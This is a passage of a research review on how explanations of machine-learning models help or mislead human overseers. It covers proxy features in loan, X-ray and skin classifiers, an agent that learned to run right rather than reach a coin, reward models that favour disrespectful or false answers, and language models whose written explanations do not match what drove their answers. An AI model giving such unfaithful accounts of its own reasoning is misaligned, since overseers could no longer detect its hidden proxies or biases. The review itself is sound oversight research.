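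*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, looked at features on which counsellors and the model agreed. It identified seven features that best predicted the counsellors' final assessments, such as age and previous long-term unemployment. Seeing the explanation raised counsellors' confidence by 0.28 points more, on a five-point scale, when it listed at least four of these features than when it listed none. This difference fell to 0.03 points when the comparison included cases with one or two of the features.

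The final assessments partly reflect the model's advice, so the seven features don't come purely from the counsellors' beliefs. But the researchers found similar effects with features that led counsellors to depart from the model. When counsellors raised the risk assessment, the gain in confidence was 0.27 points larger if the explanation listed at least two features that usually led them to do so than if it listed none.

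The paper illustrates the danger with two job candidates whom a model predicts will perform equally well. The explanation mentions a PhD for one and an online certificate for the other. An employer who values PhDs will feel surer about the first candidate and may hire that person, despite the equal predictions. If the explanation mentioned a proxy that matched the employer's beliefs, the employer would likewise feel surer without good reason.

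### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, tested the effect of familiarity with the subject. Some participants used a drink-driving app like the one in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Others used an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, based on features such as pH and exposure time. Participants saw 16 cases with the app's decision and either a counterfactual or a causal explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then judged 16 new cases without help. The four experiments had 731 participants in total (Celar, 2023, *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*).

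In the two experiments where the apps were correct, people found the explanations more helpful and made more accurate judgements when the subject was alcohol, which they knew about, than when it was chemicals. In the other two, the apps gave incorrect decisions and explanations, and both results reversed.

The lower ratings are encouraging for oversight because they suggest that people who knew something about drinking noticed that the faulty app's explanations made no sense, while people who knew nothing about the chemicals had less reason to object. Participants were also less accurate at predicting the app's decisions, probably because they expected it to follow the real rules about alcohol, much as people without highlighting expected the last-word model to answer the question. This doesn't explain why they were also less accurate when they made their own decisions. Perhaps the faulty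 explanations made them doubt what they knew.

Celar reports that counterfactual explanations were no better than causal ones at helping people predict a correct app's decisions, but they did help people make more accurate decisions of their own. This advantage appeared only when the AI was correct, so an overseer can't assume that a format that helps people use a sound model will also help them catch a faulty one.

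The apps in these experiments made wrong decisions, which is a different problem from relying on a proxy. Someone who knows that a full stomach slows alcohol absorption can recognise a decision that gets this backwards. But if a model uses attendance at a women's college as a proxy for gender, each of its decisions may look reasonable on its own.

### When knowing the subject helps

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the ways explanations go wrong and includes a category for "counterintuitive" explanations, which contradict what an expert already knows. They point out that such an explanation is not necessarily a failure. It can lead the expert to a real fault in the model, but it can also lead her to reject an accurate prediction. An explanation that looks reasonable can lead her to accept an inaccurate prediction.

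| | The feature looks reasonable to the reader | The feature looks odd to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has good reason to use it** | Income in a loan decision. The reader rightly accepts it. | College as a sign of long-term unemployment, if the link is real. The reader may wrongly override the model. |
| **The feature is an illegitimate proxy** | A women's college that the reader takes for a weak college. The reader misses the proxy. | A hospital tag on an X-ray. The reader has a chance to detect the proxy. |

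Domain knowledge changes which features look suspicious. A loan officer who knows that Bryn Mawr admits only women will find its negative score odd, which helps her detect the proxy. But people can also use what they know to justify a proxy, as when participants in the loan experiment decided that the colleges with negative scores must be bad ones.

The same knowledge can lead one person to accept a proxy feature and another to detect it. Doctors know, for example, that lying down is linked to fluid around the lungs. On seeing that a model uses the patient's position, one doctor might conclude that it has learned something sensible about how ill people are, while another might realise that it has learned how hospitals take X-rays and will miss fluid in patients who can stand. The difference is whether they ask if the feature would still work for other patients. None of the experiments described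 here tested whether experts ask this question without a prompt.

Bove and colleagues list proposals to remove the conflict between explanations and users' beliefs, either by building users' knowledge into the explanations or by changing the model so that its explanations fit what users already know. Changing the model may be useful if the users are right. Adjusting only the explanations would make illegitimate features seem to fit users' beliefs while the model stayed the same, and overseers would no longer see the oddities that could have alerted them.

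### Trust in AI as a prior

An overseer's general trust in AI is a prior, like the 5 or 50 per cent in the updating example, and whether it helps her depends on how often the AI is wrong. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 people judge whether an AI had answered questions about short texts correctly. Each person saw four correct and four incorrect answers, most with highlighting or a written explanation. People who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations tended to judge the answers more accurately.

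As the researchers acknowledge, this may be partly because half the answers were wrong. Someone who believed every answer would have scored 50 per cent. If the AI had been right 95 per cent of the time, that person would have scored 95 per cent and might have beaten the sceptics. It is also unclear whether distrust helped participants catch errors or catching errors made them trust the AI less, because they rated their trust after judging all eight answers.

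Integrated Gradients got the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust. The people who saw it made the most accurate judgements, though the differences in accuracy between groups weren't significant. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people compare the highlighted words with their own idea of what is relevant, and accept the answer if the two match. They call this "explanation confirmation bias". Highlighting that looked wrong may have made people check the text for themselves.

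In the study of university students, experience with AI seems to have worked as a sceptical prior. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct first choice, students with experience gave in 32.3 per cent of the time and those without it 40.2 per cent. But experienced students also changed their minds less often when the AI was right and they were wrong, 47.1 per cent of the time compared with 51.0. Most of the difference between the groups therefore looks like response bias, meaning that experienced students were less inclined to switch whether or not the AI was right.

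Written explanations had a stronger effect on people without experience, who followed the AI almost as often when it was wrong (73.3 per cent of the time) as when it was right (76.7 per cent). Experienced people who read the same kind of text followed the AI 51.1 per cent of the time when it was right and 36.9 per cent when it was wrong. This suggests that they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but Spillner and colleagues did not test the differences between these subgroups.

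### Remedies

Researchers have tested ways to limit the influence of prior beliefs, though not on people looking for proxies. One is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Spillner and colleagues cite earlier work in which this and similar designs reduced overreliance on AI, although people liked these designs less. In their own data, however, participants who spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. An overseer who has already decided to refuse an applicant may defend that decision, and if the model agrees, she will have even less reason to look at the explanation.

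Showing explanations side by side, as in Kim and colleagues' second task, prevents people from agreeing with all of them. An overseer could compare explanations this way for two similar applicants, one from a women's college and one from a co-educational college. Warnings are another option, but warnings about planted signals and about mistaking correlations for causes, the two kinds tested so far, seem to have made people more cautious in general without clearly improving their judgement.

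González and colleagues recommend that researchers test explanations on models of different quality, use invented topics where that suits the task, and give participants enough time, because time pressure strengthens belief bias. These controls make experiments more trustworthy but don't help an overseer who has to judge a real model in a field she knows.

Wan and colleagues propose teaching decision-makers how the model works in general, discouraging them from reading its explanations as causal, and showing them how past cases turned out. They did not test these proposals. The counsellors in their experiment received no feedback on their accuracy, so they could not learn whether they or the model had been right about college. Feedback would probably have helped them, but it could mislead the loan officer. If past discrimination lowered women's repayment rates, the records will seem to show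 that the model was right to mark their colleges down.

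## Audits of medical and commercial models

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew in advance what was wrong with the model. People who audit a real model usually don't. They can test any feature they suspect, but they can't tell how many others they have missed.

### Lettering on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The teams had taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and those of other people from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering on the images, therefore predicted the disease perfectly in the training data.

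DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what networks learn from such data. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked, reports that they suspected shortcuts from the start because so little training data existed for a new disease. They trained their own replicas of the published networks instead of auditing the originals, and eventually trained hundreds, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*.

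Their first dataset imitated the published ones by combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. For the second, they took X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 from the same region of Spain, which they expected to give a model fewer shortcuts.

Testing the networks on new data revealed a problem before anyone looked for particular shortcuts. In the 2020 preprint, the networks' AUC was above 0.99 on unseen X-rays from the sources used in training. On the other dataset, it fell to 0.76 or 0.70, depending on which dataset they had trained on. The Spanish data had not solved the problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee also tried simpler networks and stricter labels, but the drop remained.

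They then used heat maps to find out what the networks had learned. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked the letters that show which side of the body is which, and also the edges of the image and the diaphragm. As in the tests with planted proxies, a mark on a feature was only weak evidence that the network relied on it.

The researchers also trained an image generator to make X-rays of people without COVID-19 look like X-rays of people with it, and vice versa. The generator changed how opaque the lungs looked, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. The resulting images resemble counterfactual explanations, but the generator learned from the two sets of X-rays and not from the classifier, so they show what a classifier could use to tell the sets apart. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the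 new class, so they must have used something the generator changed, but this could have been the lungs, the markers or both.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee edited X-rays by hand to test whether the network relied on side markers and shoulder position. They swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In another X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the COVID-19 images. They report the network's outputs as log odds, and the table also shows them as probabilities of COVID-19.

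| Edit | Output before | Output after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray receives the positive one's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Positive X-ray receives the negative one's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative X-ray | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

For comparison, the researchers replaced 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. The reported significance levels imply that at most four of the 1,000 had a larger effect than the edit they were testing. This is good evidence that the network responded to the markers and the shoulders, but results from individual X-rays can't establish how often either feature determined the diagnosis.

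None of the three edits quite raised the output above 50 per cent. An explanation limited to single changes that reverse the diagnosis would have left out the marker, even though the marker raised one patient's probability from about one in a million to one in two.

The fall in AUC had already shown that something was wrong. The researchers used the explanations to identify possible causes, which they needed in order to know what to edit. Explanations might matter more for shortcuts that also work at other hospitals. When DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, the AUC stayed above 0.94 on the other dataset. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both hospitals, a network that used sex as a shortcut could still do fairly well at the second.

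At least one detector of this kind, COVID-Net, seems to have reached several hospitals, according to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts*. It is unclear whether anyone used it on patients. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or non-existent.

### Dermatologists compare altered pictures of skin

The COVID-19 researchers interpreted the images themselves, with their suspicions in mind. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) had two dermatologists interpret their images without telling them which was which.

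Researchers examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. Two came from free phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, which the researchers unpacked to extract the models. Two were academic models, and the fifth was the researchers' smaller version of a competition winner. None of the five did well on a set of 282 images that had not been public when the researchers obtained the models.

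For each classifier, the researchers trained a generator to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. An earlier form of the method could also make changes that had no effect on the classifier, much like the faint background changes that misled participants in Sixt and colleagues' study, so the researchers altered the training to discourage such changes. They also discarded pictures with visible flaws, which left 192 photographs with a pair of versions for each classifier.

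The dermatologists saw the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier had produced a pair or which version it had classified as malignant. They said which version looked more like melanoma, then described in their own words every difference they noticed. The researchers turned the descriptions of the first 100 pairs into a list to speed up the rest, but the dermatologists could still add to it. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take one person roughly 24 hours.

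| Difference the dermatologists described | Version that showed it more | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, with one exception | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Yes |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign in magnified images, sometimes malignant in ordinary photographs | Not an established sign |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | No, probably lighting or camera settings |
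| Darker surrounding skin in ordinary photographs | Malignant | No, could be skin tone, lighting or camera settings |

Sixt and colleagues told their participants which five attributes to consider. These dermatologists had no list at first, yet they noticed differences in lighting and hair that they would not have learned to look for from any textbook. This is some of the best evidence that people can find unexpected features in counterfactual images. But these participants were specialists with many hours for the task, and they knew every pair contained a difference that affected a classifier's output.

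DeGrave, Cai and colleagues tested one of the suspected features directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 magnified images in their collection and running the classifiers again. Pinker images made the academic model DeepDerm more likely to answer "benign" and Scanoma more likely to answer "malignant", as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. Most of the other attributes couldn't be tested this way because existing software couldn't reliably change them one at a time. The researchers take the colour result as validation of those attributes too. It makes their method more credible, but it doesn't prove that the dermatologists were right about other attributes, such as hair.

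The darker skin matters most for fairness, but the pictures can't show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone itself or to lighting. If they respond to skin tone, they may raise more false alarms for people with dark skin. They may still treat these people differently if they respond to lighting, because many cameras render dark skin less accurately. A developer would need to know which it is, since better lighting would fix only the second problem.

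The audit by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues can't rank features by importance. They counted how often the dermatologists mentioned each difference, which depends on how easy the difference is to see. A subtle change that strongly affects a classifier could come low on the list or not appear at all.

The dermatologists agreed most often with Scanoma about which version of an image looked malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate. An overseer who chose the classifier whose counterfactuals looked most sensible to an expert would have passed over more accurate ones. This resembles the belief bias in the experiments on highlighted words.

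### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

A dermatologist can say that a picture became pinker, but explaining why pinkness should predict cancer may take knowledge of cameras or of how hospitals collect data. For *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) therefore convened a panel that included machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist for each type of image. Google funded the study and employed most of the researchers.

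The panel examined classifiers for eight tasks, using photographs of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. The software searched an image generator's internal settings for ones that changed the classifier's output by more than 0.15 in many images, and always in the same direction. It then showed the panel the same image with one of these settings turned up or down. The clinical specialist suggested what had changed, and the whole panel discussed why the change might help the classifier.

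| Change in the image | Prediction it made more likely | The panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger heart | Abnormal chest X-ray | A known sign of disease |
| Thicker, denser eyeliner | Low haemoglobin | Women of reproductive age often have low haemoglobin, and make-up use also depends on sex and age |
| Less of the pale ring that forms around the cornea with age | Poor control of blood sugar | The sickest patients had left the screening programme, so the older ones who remained were fairly healthy |
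| Different exposure | Abnormal chest X-ray | Hospitals use portable machines for sicker patients, and exposure varies more on those machines |
| Lower collarbones | Black patient | Perhaps the mix of X-ray types in the training data |

Eyeliner is a proxy much like the women's college. It is linked to haemoglobin because both vary with sex and age, so a reader needs to know about people as well as eyes to see the connection. Some evidence supported the panel's explanation, because the same change also made the classifier more likely to predict that the patient was female. The panel concluded that developers would need to address this proxy before using such a model.

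The software had measured how turning up the setting affected the classifier's output, and the panel used the word "eyeliner" to describe how it changed the picture. If the setting also darkened the eyelashes, the classifier might have responded to those. Researchers could test this by adding eyeliner to photographs with an image editor, as others did with glasses and the age-estimating model. Lang and colleagues present the panel's interpretations as hypotheses and leave such tests to later research.

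The panel's explanations of why a feature helps are further removed from the evidence. In the exposure case, the paper links abnormality to overexposed images in one place and to underexposed images in others. The panel's explanation would fit either version, because portable machines produce more variable images. Readers therefore can't use it to determine which version is correct, and confirming one of them would add little support for the explanation.

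The panel had reason to expect the classifier to associate high collarbones with Black patients, because collarbones sit higher in portable X-rays and Black patients in the United States have higher rates of hospitalisation. The classifier had learned the opposite association. The panel then pointed out that portable X-rays in this training set came disproportionately from white patients. That may well be the reason, but knowledgeable people can explain almost any result once they have seen it. Retraining the classifier on data with an equal mix of X-ray types would be a fair test of the explanation.

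The experts could see some changes in the picture but couldn't describe them clearly or explain why they should matter. An overseer in that position has noticed a feature but can't judge whether it is legitimate.

### Twitter's picture-cropping tool

Users found racial bias in Twitter's cropping tool without any explanation software. Sixt and colleagues cite this as a sign that people often discover real biases just by inspecting a model's outputs.

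Cropping suits this approach unusually well because anyone can give the tool a picture of two people and see which one it keeps. A COVID-19 diagnosis, by contrast, looks the same whether the network based it on the lungs or on the lettering. The users also didn't need access to the model, whereas DeGrave, Cai and colleagues could audit only models they could obtain in full, and the developers of some well-known skin classifiers refused to share theirs.

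Comparing crops shows that the tool treats people differently, but it doesn't by itself show which feature is responsible. The tool might respond to skin colour, or to the contrast between a face and its background. A company can withdraw the tool without knowing which, but it would need to know before it could repair the tool with any confidence.

The two approaches also overlap. Swapping the markers on two X-rays is a way of comparing outputs, and the COVID-19 researchers needed explanations only to decide what to swap. Twitter's users didn't need an explanation to think of comparing people by skin colour, because racial bias is a familiar worry, but few people would think of comparing patients by their eyeliner without one.

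### How practitioners look for faults

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, studied how people who build machine-learning models audit one in an hour, whereas researchers who publish audits usually set aside months. They interviewed 18 practitioners and used the answers to design an interface with many kinds of explanation. They then watched 18 practitioners use it to decide whether a bird classifier was ready to deploy.

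The researchers had planted faults in this classifier, so the study measures how people work on a known problem. Some faults caused visible errors. For instance, the classifier recognised Gila woodpeckers by the cactus in the picture and failed when there was no cactus. Other faults did not lower its test results. It recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, which worked in testing because the test pictures had water too.

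On average, participants identified 3.5 faults along with a suitable correction, and the best found seven. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how many faults participants would have found without them. Three experienced participants, whom the researchers left out of their charts, didn't want to search for faults by looking at the features a model uses, and each found fewer than two.

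Participants generally started from a table of the classifier's errors and looked for the causes. They rarely considered that the classifier might be right for the wrong reason, and found such faults only by accident or when the researchers prompted them. Some assumed that anything the heat map marked in a correctly classified picture was a relevant feature. These habits are a serious weakness when looking for proxies, as was the university students' habit of skipping explanations when the AI agreed with them.

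A warning about this assumption led participants to reconsider. Displaying a list of the features that the classifier used across the whole dataset also helped. Five participants read through the list and quickly questioned "cactus" and "water". The list covered every class, so it also included the features behind the classifier's correct answers.

Many participants formed a theory from a few pictures. One decided early that the classifier relied too much on colour, found pictures of several species that seemed to confirm this, and did not look for other faults or for the particular colours involved. Others checked their theories against more pictures or against the list of features. In the earlier interviews, where practitioners had fewer explanations, most did not check their theories this way.

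Only half of the participants used the interface's search function, which let them look up how the classifier had handled pictures with or without a given feature. Most found it easier to look at what was already on the screen. Those who liked searching said it worked best when they already knew which features tend to cause trouble. One, who worked with medical images, wanted to search X-rays for parts of pacemakers. Even this function only compared existing pictures, so a picture with a cactus might also differ from one without in the bird's pose or the light. Balayn and colleagues had judged picture editing too difficult to build into the interface.

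### The audits that nobody publishes

All three medical audits found something, but audits that find nothing are harder to publish. If 100 teams each studied explanations of a model with a serious shortcut, and only the ten that found it published, readers would see a success rate of 100% instead of 10%.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee cite six papers on COVID-19 detectors whose training data had the flaw they describe. Three of the six mention explanations or interpretability in their titles. Explanations evidently didn't stop these teams from reporting high performance. We don't know whether the teams overlooked the lettering, saw it and thought it harmless, or used explanations that didn't show it. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues likewise write that people who apply explanation methods to medical models often miss severe faults.

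Unlike those teams, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected a problem and had a fall in AUC to explain. Their success shows that explanations can help people narrow down a problem they already suspect. It is much weaker evidence that explanations would alert someone who thinks the model is sound, which was also harder for Adebayo and colleagues' participants.

False alarms are just as hard to count, because none of the three medical audits included a model known to be sound. We can't tell how many suspicious features the same experts would have described in one. Auditors could find out by adding a sound model and a model with a planted shortcut to the real ones, without telling the people who read the explanations.

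When two people work independently, as the dermatologists did, their lists can also be used to estimate roughly how many features both missed. If one lists 12 real features and the other lists 10, with 8 on both lists, the second person has found two-thirds of the first person's 12. If she also found two-thirds of all the features, there are 15 in total. Together they have listed 14, so they have probably missed about one. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by checking how many animals they catch twice. The estimate is too low if some features are hard for everybody to see, and it can't include a shortcut that the generated images never show.

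## Explanations of reward functions and language models

A loan model reads perhaps a dozen fields, and an auditor can test them all in an afternoon. There is no such list for a learned reward function, which scores an agent's behaviour during training, or for a language model, which reads and writes free text. A series of moves or a paragraph has countless features, and any of them could be the proxy. A fault in a reward function also affects every agent trained on it, because the agents learn to do whatever scores well. But a language model can write an explanation of its own output, which an X-ray classifier can't.

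### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the coin game, where it earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The agent dodged enemies and obstacles competently, and its behaviour looked faultless as long as the coin was at the right-hand end. A single level with the coin elsewhere could reveal that it had learned to head for the right-hand end rather than the coin.

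Moving the coin is a counterfactual test run from outside, like changing the college on a loan application. It showed that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, but it didn't show what the agent was pursuing. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to confirm that it had learned to move to the right. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape.

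An explanation of the reward function would not have revealed that the coin-running agent relied on a proxy, because the reward function was correct. An explanation of the agent itself could also have misled an overseer. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The two had learned different proxies, so an accurate explanation of the critic could still have given the wrong reason for the agent's moves.

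Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But a developer would first have to suspect that the coin's position mattered.

### Pairs of behaviours

A reward function learned from data can itself rely on proxy features. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) explain such functions by showing two short stretches of behaviour that start in the same situation, along with the average reward for each. For example, a car gets +4 for driving straight on and +2 for swerving towards the next lane. A reader might conclude that the function penalises swerving.

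They tested the method in a simple grid world that represents a burning building, where the player rescues people and fights the fire. They trained an agent on a known reward function, recorded 1,000 of its runs, and used an algorithm to infer a reward function from the recordings. A second agent, trained on the inferred function, produced the runs to be explained. For each run, the software built a pair in three steps:

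1. It treated every moment in the run as a possible starting point.
2. From each starting point, it generated a different series of moves. One method searched through many possible continuations. A faster one made three moves that departed from the original and then let the agent carry on.
3. It scored each pair on six criteria and kept the best. The criteria were a large difference in reward, similarity between the two stretches, novelty compared with earlier pairs, a starting point where the choice of move mattered, realistic behaviour, and brevity.

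The researchers used a neural network in place of the human learner. They described each stretch of behaviour with 46 hand-designed features, such as the time spent using an item or the average distance from an object. The network was trained on 800 pairs of stretches to predict the reward for each stretch and the difference between the two rewards. On new pairs, its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards, so they accounted for at most about 36 per cent of the variation. The network learned most from pairs found by the thorough search and much less from pairs made from random moves.

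This shows that the pairs contain information about the reward function, but not that people could extract it. The network received the differences between two stretches of behaviour as numbers, whereas a person would have to notice them, and few people would study 800 pairs. However, a person might have discovered a proxy outside the 46 features, which the network could not have done. Nobody had to judge whether the rewards were appropriate, and the experiment didn't compare a faulty reward function with a sound one. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence about human users and tested only one reward function in one environment. They also warn that brevity, which barely helped the network, may matter more to people, who can't compare many features at once.

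The method also cannot distinguish a proxy from the real goal when the two always occur together. It changes the agent's moves but not the environment, which guarantees that every alternative could really happen. If someone learned a reward function from recordings of the coin game, every stretch of play that reached the end of a level would also reach the coin, so no pair could show which of the two the function rewarded unless someone moved the coin.

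### What a chatbot's reward model prefers

Many developers train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers to prompts. A score means little alone, but the model prefers whichever of two answers has the higher score. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley et al., 2024) explains these preferences by rewriting the answers.

Suppose the reward model *r* prefers answer *y*₊ to answer *y*₋ for the prompt *x*. A language model rewrites *y*₊ to make it worse in one respect, such as clarity or harmlessness, and keeps the other changes small. If the new version *y*₊′ satisfies

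*r*(*x*, *y*₊′) < *r*(*x*, *y*₋)

the preference has flipped, and the rewritten answer is a counterfactual. The software also tries to improve *y*₋ until it overtakes *y*₊. It repeats this for 15 attributes and many prompts, then reports how often each attribute flips the preference.

One of three reward models was especially sensitive to changes in harmlessness on prompts about harmful topics. It was also the only one trained on the dataset those prompts came from, so the researchers had independent reason to expect the difference that the method found.

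The method also revealed undesirable preferences. The same model rightly preferred an evasive answer to a question about betting on dog fights, but it scored that answer higher when a rewrite made it disrespectful or added false information. Adding detail on how to pick a winning dog raised the rejected answer's score, in one version above that of the evasive answer. Two larger reward models also favoured disrespectful rewrites.

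Two models can share a preference for different reasons. In one example, both preferred an answer that withheld information about the owner of a phone number. The first model's preference flipped for five of the attributes that had lowered the score most, including assertiveness and relevance. The second model's preference flipped for only two, sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had the more trustworthy reasons. This is plausible, but the first model's preference also flipped for sensitivity, so it may have given privacy some weight too.

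The method relies on a list of 15 attributes, although free text seemed to make such a list unnecessary. If a reward model favoured bullet points, the method would reveal this only if a rewrite happened to add or remove some. A rewrite may also change more than the intended attribute, since a ruder answer might also be more direct. Whether a preference flips depends partly on how close the two scores were originally. Jiang and colleagues read the examples themselves and did not test whether other people would notice the same faults.

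### Counterfactuals that a language model writes about itself

An overseer can ask a language model what change would have altered its answer. If it replies "I would have approved her with an income of $65,000," it is only predicting its own behavior, and someone has to submit the altered application in a new conversation to check the prediction. A counterfactual from search software may look the same, but the software has already run the loan model on the altered application.

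Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used this kind of check in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* They asked models to reverse the sentiment of a text with as few edits as possible. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) also measured whether the changes were larger than necessary. They gave seven models simple tasks with two to four features, such as predicting from someone's age and education whether they earn over $50,000. Because they collected each model's answer for every combination of features, they knew the smallest change that would alter a given answer.

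| | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest one |
|---|---|---|
| The change altered the model's answer (income task) | 97% | 36% |
| The change was the smallest that would have done so (all three tasks) | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When the models were free to choose, they made changes so large that almost any model would have changed its answer. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible value for every feature in 46 per cent of cases. Such an explanation is true but doesn't show which features matter. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to alter their answer, so their explanations were false. Either kind of explanation could mislead a loan officer. If the model changed the applicant's income, job and college all at once, she couldn't tell that the college mattered. If it changed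 only the income, and by too little, she would get a false account of the decision.

The models seem not to have tried to predict their own behaviour. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no attempt to work out what the model itself would answer in 30 samples of one model's written reasoning. Telling the model to do this raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

Randomness could explain some failures, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that an earlier test of this kind is sound only for models that always give the same answer. But when Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had one model repeat the income task with 50 different wordings, 91.4 per cent of its failed counterfactuals failed every time.

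That earlier test, *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), asked seven models to revise inputs to produce a specified answer. On school mathematics problems, most models succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. In one case, a model had to revise a problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

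Smaller models mostly did better than larger ones in that study. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, which tested ten models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of counterfactuals that changed the model's answer was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. The two studies used different tasks, and Kalyvas and colleagues included models with as few as one billion parameters, whose failures may account for much of the trend. None of these studies covers models released in 2026.

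A changed answer is also weak evidence that the counterfactual has identified what the model relies on. Replacing "excellent" with "terrible" in a film review would change almost any model's answer, including that of a model that also used a shortcut. Kalyvas and colleagues measured the share of edits that fell within passages people had marked as evidence, and treated a high share as a sign of quality. Like the human-drawn digits that Delaney and colleagues used as a standard, this measure would penalize an explanation that exposed a proxy.

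When the researchers told models to name the key evidence before editing it, the edits matched human judgement better but changed the answer less often, so the explanations looked more sensible but were less faithful.

### Who can predict the model from its explanation?

Most self-explanations give reasons in ordinary prose. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help with forward prediction. Five language models predicted how another model would answer a similar question, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

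(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70 to 79 per cent with the explanation, for instance, the gain would be 9 of the 30 possible points, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the results ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

Part of the gain may come from hearing any sensible argument for the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this by substituting an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. These borrowed explanations achieved 28 to 33 per cent, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for the models' own. The researchers see the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But the difference is small, and most of the benefit didn't depend on such knowledge. A borrowed explanation would be likely to omit an unusual proxy.

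In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and wrote that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

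The model explained its choice with a neutral principle, but swapping the genders showed that gender had affected the choice. An overseer who read only the explanation would have had no reason to suspect this. One swapped pair can't establish that the model consistently favors one gender, but it does show that the stated principle did not determine the answer. On the income task, by contrast, changing a person's sex or race did not make misleading explanations more common.

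Human readers gain less than these figures suggest. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after showing them its answer to a related question.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions by people | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

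With the explanation, people gave 14 more correct answers out of 700, and their confidence rose by more than a point. They always answered first without the explanation, so practice may account for some of the change. In a few cases, people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

Language models doing a similar task improved by about 15 to 30 percentage points, depending on which model made the predictions. When people and a language model were given the same answers to predict, their predictions matched only about 60 per cent of the time. Results from language models are therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation would help a human overseer.

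### Cues that the written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also plant a cue in a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. They ask the question with and without the cue to see whether it changes the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced a well-known version in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

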